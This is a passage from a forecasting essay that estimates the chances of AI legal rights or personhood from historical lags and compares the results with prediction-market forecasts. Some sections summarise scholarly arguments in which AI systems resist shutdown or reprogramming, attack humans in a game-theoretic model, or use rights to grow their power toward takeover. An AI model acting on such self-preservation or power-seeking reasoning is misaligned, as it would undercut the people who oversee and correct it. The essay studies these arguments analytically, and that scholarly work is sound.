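| European Private Company, later EU Inc. | 2008 | 18+ | – |
| SUP | 2014 | 12+ | – |

For animals, the first recognition is the Argentine ruling that freed Cecilia the chimpanzee, and the unmet demand is for great apes' rights in national law. For fetuses, the first recognition is Missouri's statute, and the unmet demand is for recognition under the US Constitution.

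The list is not perfectly consistent. It counts four women's suffrage campaigns separately even though they borrowed from one another, but leaves out New Zealand's forest and river and Spain's lagoon because they applied an idea Ecuador had already put into law. Married women's property rights belong only partly on the moral route.

### From lags to probabilities

The eleven moral campaigns took a combined 322 years to win their first recognitions, a hazard rate of 3.4 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of a year without recognition is 0.966. The chance of no recognition in the eight years to the end of 2034 is 0.966 to the eighth power, or 76 per cent, which leaves a 24 per cent chance that AI wins its first recognition by then.

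Legal systems granted fuller recognition nine times in 556 years of waiting, a rate of 1.6 per cent a year. They adopted the business forms six times in 97 years, a rate of 6.2 per cent a year.

| By the end of | First recognition, moral route | Fuller recognition, moral route | New business form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 7% | 3% | 12% |
| 2030 | 13% | 6% | 23% |
| 2034 | 24% | 12% | 40% |
| 2039 | 36% | 19% | 56% |
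| 2049 | 55% | 31% | 77% |

The Kaplan–Meier medians for the three columns are 23, 62 and 7 years. Dropping the unfinished cases would cut the median for fuller recognition from 62 years to 51 and raise the chance of a new business form by the end of 2034 from 40 per cent to 53.

A constant rate fits the moral campaigns fairly well. Of the ten that had won no recognition after a decade, three won their first in the next eight years, which is not far from the 24 per cent that the constant rate predicts. But only one of the eleven won any recognition in its first eight years, so the constant rate is probably too high for a campaign that has just begun.

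Eleven recognitions are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if every case in the table were a perfect precedent for AI, sampling error alone would give a range of about 13 to 40 per cent for the probability of a first recognition by the end of 2034.

### Which choice matters most?

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Every figure is a chance of recognition by the end of 2034.

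| Assumption | Chance |
|---|---|
| Eleven moral campaigns, first recognition | 24% |
| Only the eight human campaigns | 23% |
| Only nature, animals and fetuses | 29% |
| Women's suffrage as a single campaign | 30% |
| Adding New Zealand's forest and river, Spain's lagoon and Ireland's fetal amendment | 30% |
| Adding one forgotten failure, 50 years long, for each campaign | 10% |
| Fuller recognition, one country | 12% |
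| Fuller recognition, any of three independent countries | 32% |
| Fuller recognition, any of ten independent countries | 73% |
| Business forms instead of moral campaigns | 40% |
| t/(T+t) rule, counting from Putnam, 1964 | 11% |
| t/(T+t) rule, counting from Lehman-Wilzig, 1981 | 15% |
| t/(T+t) rule, counting from Solum, 1992 | 19% |
| t/(T+t) rule, counting from the European Parliament, 2017 | 45% |

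Adding or removing known moral campaigns barely changes the 24 per cent estimate, but allowing for one forgotten failure per recorded campaign cuts it to 10 per cent. That ratio is only a guess, because nobody knows how many failures have been forgotten. Every moral campaign in the table won at least something, which suggests that failures are missing, and this bias makes the true figure more likely to be below 24 per cent than above it.

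The forecast depends most on how many countries are deciding independently. If each has a 1.6 per cent chance a year, fuller recognition somewhere by the end of 2034 is likely with ten countries and almost certain with nearly 200. However, no country has yet granted it, which rules out the larger numbers. If fifty countries had been considering AI rights independently at that rate since 2017, the chance that none would have acted by now is only about 1 in 3,000. For ten countries the chance is 20 per cent, or 0.4 per cent if they started in 1992. Three countries would be consistent with the record from either date. So small a number makes sense if most governments have never considered the question and the rest watch one another.

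The start date has the next largest effect. It doesn't affect the probability under a constant hazard rate, but it changes the probability under the t/(T+t) rule from 11 per cent to 45 per cent.

The 45 per cent figure is the least believable of these. The rule gives young campaigns too high a probability of success, and the European Parliament's resolution was barely a campaign. The earlier start dates give probabilities that are too low, because they include decades with almost no lobbying. An estimate between 15 and 25 per cent seems reasonable for a first right held by an AI itself.

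One could also argue that the campaign has not started, because there is nobody yet to campaign for. The median respondent to Caviola and Saad's survey gave a 40 per cent chance that a digital mind, a computer system capable of experience, would exist by 2040. The survey's seven professional forecasters gave a median of 15 per cent, while the specialists in digital minds gave about 50.

If the lag is counted from the arrival of such a system, a rate of 3.4 per cent a year gives a 29 per cent chance of recognition within ten years. Multiplying this by the chance that such a system arrives by 2040 gives 12 per cent using the whole group's estimate and 4 per cent using the professional forecasters'. This calculation leaves out the possibility that a legislature gives rights to an AI that has no experiences, perhaps because voters believe it has them.

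### An estimate for each level

Level 2 has two usable precedents. Britain banned the slave trade 20 years after the first organised campaign, and banned cruelty to farm animals 22 years after the first bill against bull-baiting. Together, these give two recognitions in 42 years, a rate of 4.8 per cent a year. The rate falls to 2.9 per cent if robots are added as an unfinished case that began in 1999, when the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots had a website.

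Three American business forms are closer precedents for the AIC, Delaware's proposed company with an AI manager, because each needed only one state to recognise it. They took 2, 4 and 5 years. Counting from Shawn Bayern's 2014 article, the AIC has already gone 12 years without recognition, longer than any of them. Including those 12 years gives three recognitions in 23 years, or 13 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance that some state creates such a company is 43 per cent by the end of 2030 and 67 per cent by the end of 2034. The full list of business forms gives 23 and 40 per cent.

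The AIC would look faster if the count started from the governor's resolution of July 2025, but it is already behind schedule. According to Delaware News, the resolution gave the state's AI Commission until January 2026 to draft the legislation, but the published draft dates from June.

No close precedent exists for making an AI system itself a juristic person, and two very different rates could guide a forecast. The business rate would apply if legislators treated the change as just another business form, but the rate for fuller moral recognition would be a better guide if they treated it as a claim to personhood.

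For level 5, the two campaigns that seek something like human status for an entity whose claim to it is disputed are a fairer comparison than the full list of moral campaigns, most of which concern human beings. These two campaigns are for great apes in national law and for fetuses under the US Constitution. They have run for a combined 86 years without success, and adding AI's 45 years since 1981 brings the total to 131. The t/(T+t) rule then gives a probability of 8/139, or 6 per cent, by the end of 2034. Even this may be too high, since the rule assumes that recognition eventually comes.

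| Level | By the end of 2034 | By the end of 2049 |
|---|---|---|
| 2: protection from abuse | 21–32% | 49–67% |
| 3: a right enforced through a representative | 24% | 55% |
| 4: a company that an AI manages | 40–67% | 77–96% |
| 4: an AI system as a juristic person | 12–40% | 31–77% |
| 5: status close to a human being's | 6% | 15% |

Protection from abuse ought to be easier to win than a right, so the overlap between levels 2 and 3 mostly reflects how few precedents there are.

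### How the forecasts compare

The table compares each forecast with an estimate for the same kind of status. The estimates count from December 2026, but most of the forecasts were made earlier, so they allowed slightly more time for the events to happen. A difference of a few percentage points therefore means little.

| Event | Forecast | Estimate from the lags | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rights or protection anywhere in the US before 2035 | Metaculus, 15% | 21–32% | Compatible, slightly low |
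| Same event | Manifold, 36% | 21–32% | Compatible, slightly high |
| Same event | Leibowich, 75% | 21–32% | Too confident |
| US protects some AIs from cruelty before 2050 | Manifold, 73% | 49–67% | Compatible, slightly high |
| A government recognises an AI as a "person" before 2029 | Manifold, 35% | 3–12% | Too confident |
| A country grants an AI legal personhood by the end of 2030 | Manifold, 22% | 6–23% | Compatible, at the top of the range |
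| US federal law gives an AI property rights before 2040 | Manifold, 38% | 19–56% | Compatible |
| Any US law lets some AIs own property before 2050 | Manifold, 30% | 31–77% | Compatible, but low |
| A country recognises AIs as non-human persons with rights by the end of 2055 | Manifold, 58% | 64% | Compatible |
| A US court rules that an AI is a legal person | Manifold, 2050 | Even chance by 2046–2069 | Compatible |
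| US law recognises an artificial entity as a natural person | Metaculus, median 2050 | 15% by then | Too confident |
| Robots can marry, own land and vote by 2045 | Hanson, expects it | 12% | Too confident |
| Human–robot marriage is legal by 2050 | Levy, expects it | 15% | Too confident |
| No robot has human rights by 2057 | Winfield, near certain | 81% | Right direction, too confident |

In *Seeing the Future Through Fiction*, Leibowich (2023), a professional forecaster for Metaculus, put the chance of AI rights or protection somewhere in the United States before 2035 at 75 per cent. This is the boldest numerical forecast of AI rights, and was far above those of other users. He based it on two surveys in which more than a third of respondents supported rights or standing for sentient AI, and on the question's rules, under which rights or protection in any one city or county with more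 than 25,000 people would be enough. He had started at 80 per cent, but lowered the forecast after he had GPT-4 write a fictional city's charter of AI rights and saw how hard it would be to prove sentience or to confine an AI to one city.

A 75 per cent chance of recognition in the roughly twelve years then remaining would require a hazard rate of about 11 per cent a year, more than twice the rate for the two level 2 precedents and nearly as high as the rate for new American company forms. Leibowich is right that counting recognition by cities makes the event more likely. Rights of nature also began with a local government, although Tamaqua, with about 7,000 people, would have been too small to count. But Tamaqua's ordinance came 34 years after Stone's article. Public support in a survey also falls well short of a law. Leibowich expected most Americans to believe by 2035 that AI is sentient,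 but the share who thought sentient AI already existed was about the same in 2024 as in 2021.

The rule Leibowich quotes also makes the question narrower than its title in one respect. A law restricting how people treat AI counts only if its explicit aim is to protect the welfare of computer programs, so a ban on smashing robots in front of children would not be enough. But recognising "any legal rights for AIs" is enough, and a lenient judge might decide that Delaware's AIC meets that test, even though the company would hold the rights. If so, 75 per cent would be only a little too high. The 22 per cent Metaculus users gave in December 2024 was within the range for level 2, and their later 15 per cent is below it.

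In May 2026, Manifold traders put the chance of a government recognising an AI as a "person" before 2029 at 35 per cent, which is too high on any of the three rates. Over the roughly two years and seven months that remained, the rate for first moral recognition gives 9 per cent and the business rate gives 15 per cent. A symbolic announcement like Sophia's citizenship could come sooner, but the lags do not measure such announcements.

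Manifold's users may be somewhat optimistic about new rights-holders in general. In the same month, they gave a 27 per cent chance that American courts would recognise an animal as a person before 2030. This forecast is easier to check because courts have already heard cases about animals. At the time, the t/(T+t) rule gave 22 per cent when counted from the first New York lawsuit and 10 per cent when counted from the Great Ape Project. The market's rules are strict, however, and exclude a 2021 American ruling that treated hippos in Colombia as "interested persons", because the animals lived abroad.

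For the federal property market, the best comparison may be the five business forms that needed a whole country's legislature or the EU to act. They gained three recognitions in 86 years, which implies a 37 per cent chance by 2040, close to the market's 38 per cent. But all five were companies for human investors, and Manifold requires an AI to hold the rights itself. State pilot programmes do not count either, so Delaware's AIC would fail on several grounds. If the federal forecast is about right, the looser 2050 property market should be well above 30 per cent.

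Manifold's forecast for a first court ruling has moved from 2053 to 2050, and the historical lags are too imprecise to favour either date. The forecast's rules matter more than the change in date. If a court creates a category of "AI persons" with only some rights, Manifold's decision will depend on whether they have most of the rights of other legal persons, such as making contracts and owning property. A guardian's right to sue for an AI's protection would probably not be enough.

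Forecasts are most clearly overconfident at level 5. Metaculus users gave only a 22 per cent chance that US law will not recognise an artificial entity as a natural person until after the start of 2070, whereas the level 5 estimate gives about 75 per cent. Even an estimate based on all eleven moral campaigns, eight of which concern human beings, would not reach a 50 per cent chance of recognition until 2069.

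David Hanson and David Levy were even more confident, because they presented their dates as what would happen. Hanson's prediction also requires the rights to marry, own land and vote, so its probability should be lower than 12 per cent. Even women in New York, whom the law already recognised as human beings, gained control of their property 69 years before the state let them vote in 1917.

Alan Winfield predicted the opposite in 2007. The lags give about a 19 per cent chance that he is wrong over the full 50 years he considered, which is not "negligible". They also give a 24 per cent chance that AI will gain a right of some kind by the end of 2034, which is too large for forecasters who expect it never to gain one to ignore.

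### Forecasts that the lags cannot test

Traders on Manifold gave a 54 per cent chance that some country will grant legal rights to a new "nonhuman" entity by the end of 2040, with AI, robots and aliens as examples. If only AI counts, the estimate for a first right is 39 per cent, so the traders' forecast is a little high. If another species of monkey or another lagoon also counts, 54 per cent is much too low, because countries have recognised several natural features in the past decade.

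Manifold forecasts a 10 per cent chance that the US Supreme Court will first agree to hear a case on AI personhood or property ownership in the 2020s, 45 per cent for the 2030s, and 3 per cent for 2060 or later, or never. None of the historical lags measures how long a question takes to reach the Court.

The social forecasts in Caviola and Saad also have no counterpart in the table. Their median respondent gave an 80 per cent chance that at least 10,000 digital minds would be consistently demanding legal protection ten years after the first one, and a 70 per cent chance that as many would be demanding civil rights. Most earlier non-human rights-holders could not ask for anything, so such demands would be new. The closest precedents for entities speaking for themselves are enslaved people and women, whose demands went unmet for decades.

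In an essay for the Institute for Family Studies, Ehrett treats companies' use of free speech defences in lawsuits over chatbot conversations as a sign of momentum towards AI rights. But winning such a case would protect the company, not the chatbot. Ehrett also predicts that AI rights are "a matter of time", but gives no date, so the prediction cannot be tested against any historical lag.

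## Is AI too different for these precedents to apply?

The historical estimates treat AI like earlier candidates for legal status, such as rivers and chimpanzees. Unlike a river, an AI system can argue its own case, and unlike a chimpanzee, it can be copied. Such differences could make recognition of AI come faster or slower than the past lags suggest.

A feature of the AI case should change an estimate only if the earlier campaigns did not share it. Opposition from owners, for instance, delayed abolition, so the figures already partly reflect it. Adjustments are easiest to express as multiples of the yearly chance of recognition. Doubling that chance would raise the estimated probability that an AI will have gained a first right by the end of 2034 from 24 per cent to 43, and halving it would lower the probability to 13.

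### Systems that can ask for rights

In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, Hoel (2026) expects "a substantial push" for AI personhood soon, partly from AI systems themselves. An AI system could argue for its own personhood in private conversations with millions of users.

Enslaved people and women asked for legal recognition but did not get it quickly. An AI's request is weaker evidence of what it wants than theirs was, because its developer can train it to make the request. Chesterman likens treating an algorithm as a person because it sounds human to giving legal standing to an eloquent parrot.

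Developers can also train systems not to ask for rights. That would probably slow recognition, but not everywhere, because anyone can retrain a model with public weights, and a company that sells AI companions may profit from one that seems to have feelings. Hoel and Aguirre want developers to go further and adopt "qualiaphobic" networks, which would have as little capacity for consciousness as possible. This would weaken the moral case for recognition, whereas training a system to stay silent leaves open whether it has any interests.

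So far, more fluent AI does not seem to have persuaded more Americans that sentient AI exists.

### Agents that already make contracts

AI agents already buy things and make contracts for their users, and Chesterman points out that the law doesn't need to make them legal persons for this. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for American states, validates contracts made by software without treating the software as a person. If an agent orders 500 chairs instead of 50, the law treats the mistake as the user's, much as if the user had written the wrong number.

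Everyday use may therefore reduce the demand for a new legal status, and may also lead to a narrower one. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can take apart to solve particular problems. A legislature following that approach might require certain agents to carry insurance without letting them own anything else.

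### Rights as a safety measure

Legislators never had a selfish reason to give animals rights, but in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that they might have one for AI. They consider future AI systems that can plan strategically, have goals that conflict with ours, and are powerful enough to be dangerous. Under present law, such a system is property. Its owner has good reason to shut it down or reprogram it, and the system has good reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict with illustrative payoffs.

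| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each.

A right not to be mistreated may not prevent conflict between humans and AI. An AI that submits to humans has to receive more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, and humans have to keep more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. Both conditions can hold if there is 5,000 to divide, but not if there is only 3,999. The AI would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep a promise that requires them to give something up every year.

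Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. A contract not to fight would be worthless because the courts might not survive to enforce it, but courts can enforce small trades, such as a new vaccine exchanged for computing time. If a successful attack is worth 5,000 and each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades are worth more than the attack. Trade is then the better strategy for both sides if each expects the other to keep trading. If either side expects an attack, it is still rational for that side to attack first.

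The argument also requires humans to have something to sell. An AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better itself, because its computing time has more valuable uses. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy, which people also need, would have an incentive to take the energy and let humans starve.

The argument also has a weakness as a forecast, because humanity in general would benefit while the companies that own the systems would bear the cost. Salib and Goldstein do not expect those companies to give old models bank accounts unless the law requires it, and they call legal change "slow and laborious". The closest precedent is probably the Jamaican rising of 1831–32, which may have hastened abolition. Legislators who are frightened of AI might also choose to ban it rather than give it rights.

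The same benefit may be possible without giving AI agents legal rights. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026), the law professor Wulf Kaal argues that an agent with a good reputation already has something to lose. The risk of losing that reputation could deter misconduct and make accepting a temporary pause more attractive than resisting it, although this works less well if the pause might be indefinite.

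*Against Coercion* (2026) asks for much more than Salib and Goldstein do, including an AI's inalienable ownership of its own weights and of the computing power it needs to exist. A developer would then no longer own its main product. The paper leaves open which systems would qualify.

### What owners stand to lose

An AI that could keep its earnings or refuse to work would be worth less to its owner. Salib and Goldstein think the human record of granting costly rights out of kindness is "spotty, at best", and give factory farming as an example.

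But the historical lags do not show that ownership makes much difference. Slave owners had more to lose than the opponents of almost any other campaign, yet full abolition took 51 years in Britain and 90 in the United States, compared with a median of 62 for fuller recognition on the moral route. Great apes, which few people own, still lack recognition after 33 years. These few cases are weak evidence, but they give little support for a large adjustment.

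Owners may also want AI to have some kinds of legal status. Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, describes how Character.AI, a chatbot company, defended a lawsuit over the death of a teenage user. The company argued that users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's words as speech, and that the chatbot was a service and so exempt from product liability law. In May 2025 the judge accepted neither argument. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, worry that robot rights would work like corporate rights and shield companies from accountability. If they are right, AI companies have a reason to support any status that limits their liability and to oppose any that would let an AI refuse to work.

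### Which copy holds the right?

Arbel and colleagues, who proposed the AI-run A-corp, imagine someone asking an AI assistant to speed up their home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and calls in agents from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can identify the one that approved the plan. It is also unclear whether the original assistant and its copies are one AI or eighteen.

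Some rights could become absurd if their holders could be copied. Hoel notes that if AI systems could vote, their clones would soon outnumber human voters. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI a right to replicate for a similar reason. Hoel and Aguirre add that a swarm of systems lacks the single, lasting stream of experience that they think human-like personhood requires.

Lawmakers can sometimes settle such questions by writing a definition into law, as New Zealand's Parliament did when it decided how much of the Whanganui River to include in the new legal person. The A-corp uses the same approach. Each A-corp can act only with its own digital certificate, so a court can count companies without having to count AIs.

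This works at level 4, where a company holds the property. A legislature considering level 5 would still have to decide whether deleting one of seventeen identical copies wrongs anybody. Copying is therefore a serious obstacle to human-like status but hardly an obstacle to Delaware's AIC.

### Companies with almost no money

Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises an economic objection to AI-run companies from Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, which starts from how little such companies would cost to create. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an owner puts $1 million into one company, which then causes a $500,000 loss, and the victim recovers all of it. If the owner had split the money equally among a hundred companies, the one responsible would have only $10,000, and the victim would recover 2 per cent of the loss.

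Many of these companies would also run on the same model, so a single defect could cause harm through all of them at once, and insurance works badly when everyone claims together. The developer is best placed to prevent the defect but under current rules would pay only a small part of the damage. Zucca calculates that the developer would have to bear nearly all of the loss that the companies using its model cannot pay. By comparison, a seller that bundles loans into securities must keep at least 5 per cent of the risk.

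Zucca thinks limited liability could still work if the law combined liability across companies under common control, made developers liable for defects, and required them to hold capital to pay for those defects. Delaware's draft sets a minimum amount of capital for each AIC separately, so it does not solve the splitting problem. But the committee's approval process would slow down any attempt to split a business into a hundred AICs, which would together owe $100,000 a year in tax. The objection matters more if Delaware later makes the AIC permanent and drops the committee. Legislators have accepted limited liability despite similar worries before, so the objection seems more likely to slow the spread of AI-run companies than to prevent the first one.

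### Fear of losing control

Hoel and Aguirre extend their slippery-slope objection from the AIC to almost any right for AI. Hoel points out that American companies can spend money on elections, so an AI running a company could too. Hoel also expects some AI systems to use whatever rights they have to get more.

Company law offers some support for the slippery slope argument. American companies used their legal status to win constitutional rights, but they did so slowly and won only some of them, and they had human owners who wanted those rights.

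Alexander and Simon reply that a state can always dissolve a company, so it already has a way to shut down one run by AI. For an AI with human-like status, they distinguish pausing the system, with its weights and state saved, from destroying it. The law already lets officials quarantine people or detain them before trial, although those people keep their fundamental rights. Chesterman, however, doubts that a legal power to switch off a superintelligent system would be much use if the system could outwit the people trying to exercise that power.

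Salib and Goldstein think that rights matter only for moderately powerful AI systems. Weak systems pose little threat with or without rights, and the most powerful would have no reason to keep a bargain with humans. A moderately powerful system could use its wealth to become a very powerful one, so they would make its rights conditional on not using its resources to increase its ability to harm humans. That condition would be hard to enforce, because the same computing power can be used for harmless research or for an attack.

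A forecaster needs to judge whether fear of an AI takeover will persuade legislators, not whether the fear is justified. This fear is new, as nobody opposed rights for rivers on such grounds. The past lags therefore do not reflect its effect, which public support for banning sentient AI suggests could be considerable.

### Will courts act first?

Novelli and colleagues doubt that courts will make AI a legal person before a legislature acts. They think judges might do so only after AI systems have spent a long time exercising rights and filling social roles, as companies once did. They rely on Banteka's case data, in which 45 per cent of the conditions that judges cited concerned a statute and 15 per cent concerned the ability to sue and be sued.

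The exception looks hard to meet because when an AI agent makes a contract, its user acquires the rights. Even decades of trading by agents would therefore create no record of AI systems holding rights themselves.

Forrest expects judges will have to confront the question anyway, as cases about harm and responsibility reach them. Trial courts would probably do so first, with appeal courts taking a more conservative view. This is compatible with Novelli and colleagues' prediction, because a judge can confront the question and answer no.

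The estimates hardly change even if courts never act, because only one of the 17 first recognitions behind them, the ruling on Cecilia the chimpanzee, came from a court. Of the 17, 11 were on the moral route and six were for business forms. Leaving out the Cecilia ruling lowers the estimated chance of a first right for AI by the end of 2034 from 24 per cent to 22 per cent.

### Does technical progress speed up the law?

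So far, progress in AI has affected what scholars write more than it has changed the law, though many people expect rapid progress to bring rapid legal change. Novelli and colleagues find that the debate on AI personhood has followed the field's cycles of optimism and disappointment, while legislation has remained "very limited". As early as 1983, the legal writer Marshal Willick compared computers with Black people, women and corporations, and suggested that AI might win recognition by showing that it was more than a mere machine. AI systems can now do much that people in 1983 did not expect of a machine, but none has a right of its own.

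Novelli and colleagues also predicted that the European debate would stay quiet, partly because they saw no major technological shift coming soon. AI has advanced quickly since then, but EU law still treats it as a product. Their prediction has held even though one of the reasons for it was wrong, which suggests that the state of the technology was not holding the law back.

The lags show no sign of getting shorter. The eight campaigns for enslaved people and women, which began between 1775 and the 1880s, took a median of about 23 years to win their first recognition. The three for nature, animals and fetuses, which began between 1972 and 1993, also took a median of 23 years, despite enormous technological change in between. The later campaigns made different and perhaps harder demands, which could hide some acceleration, but three cases are too few to tell.

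There is good reason to expect that faster AI progress would do little to shorten the delay in legal recognition. Women did not have to become more capable before they could vote, and rivers did not change before they gained rights. The delay came from the time it took to persuade people and pass laws. Faster progress could bring forward the date when an AI system has a plausible claim to rights, but its supporters would still have to persuade legislators.

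The law can move faster when a new technology needs only a variation on an existing legal form, as with Vermont's blockchain-based LLC. The quickest legal response to AI so far has been to deny it personhood.

### How much to adjust

The multipliers in the table are rough judgements. A figure below 1 means slower recognition.

| Difference | Status affected | Multiply the yearly chance by | What to watch for |
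|---|---|---|---|
| AI can argue for itself | Any right held by an AI | 1 to 1.5 | Many more people believe that sentient AI exists |
| Developers can train AI not to ask | Any right held by an AI | 0.7 to 1 | Popular systems keep asking despite their training, which would weaken this |
| Agents already make contracts for users | AI as a juristic person | 0.8 to 1 | Courts stop enforcing such contracts, which would create demand for a new status |
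| Rights could make humans safer | Any right held by an AI | 1 to 1.5 | A legislator proposes AI property rights as a safety measure |
| AI labour is valuable to owners | Any right held by an AI | 0.7 to 1 | A large developer supports such rights, which would weaken this |
| Copies make the holder unclear | AI as a juristic person, level 5 | 0.5 to 1 | A public registry identifies agents reliably after copying, which would weaken this |
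| AI companies can be cheap and thinly funded | AI-managed companies | 0.8 to 1 | Delaware sets capital requirements for each owner, which would weaken this |
| Rights could disempower humans | Any right held by an AI, AI-managed companies | 0.6 to 1 | Congress or more states bar AI from running companies |
| Courts will not act first | Any right held by an AI | 0.91 | An appeal court recognises an AI without a statute, which would weaken this |
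| Technical progress | All | About 1 | Laws granting rights follow soon after new abilities, which would point to a higher figure |

Apart from technical progress, six of these adjustments apply to any right held by an AI. Using the middle of each range lowers the estimated chance of a first right by the end of 2034 from 24 per cent to 20 per cent. The estimate would be 7 per cent with all six at their lowest and 44 per cent with all six at their highest. The problem of copies and the ease with which agents already trade for their users are reasons to put the chance of an AI becoming a juristic person in its own name lower still.
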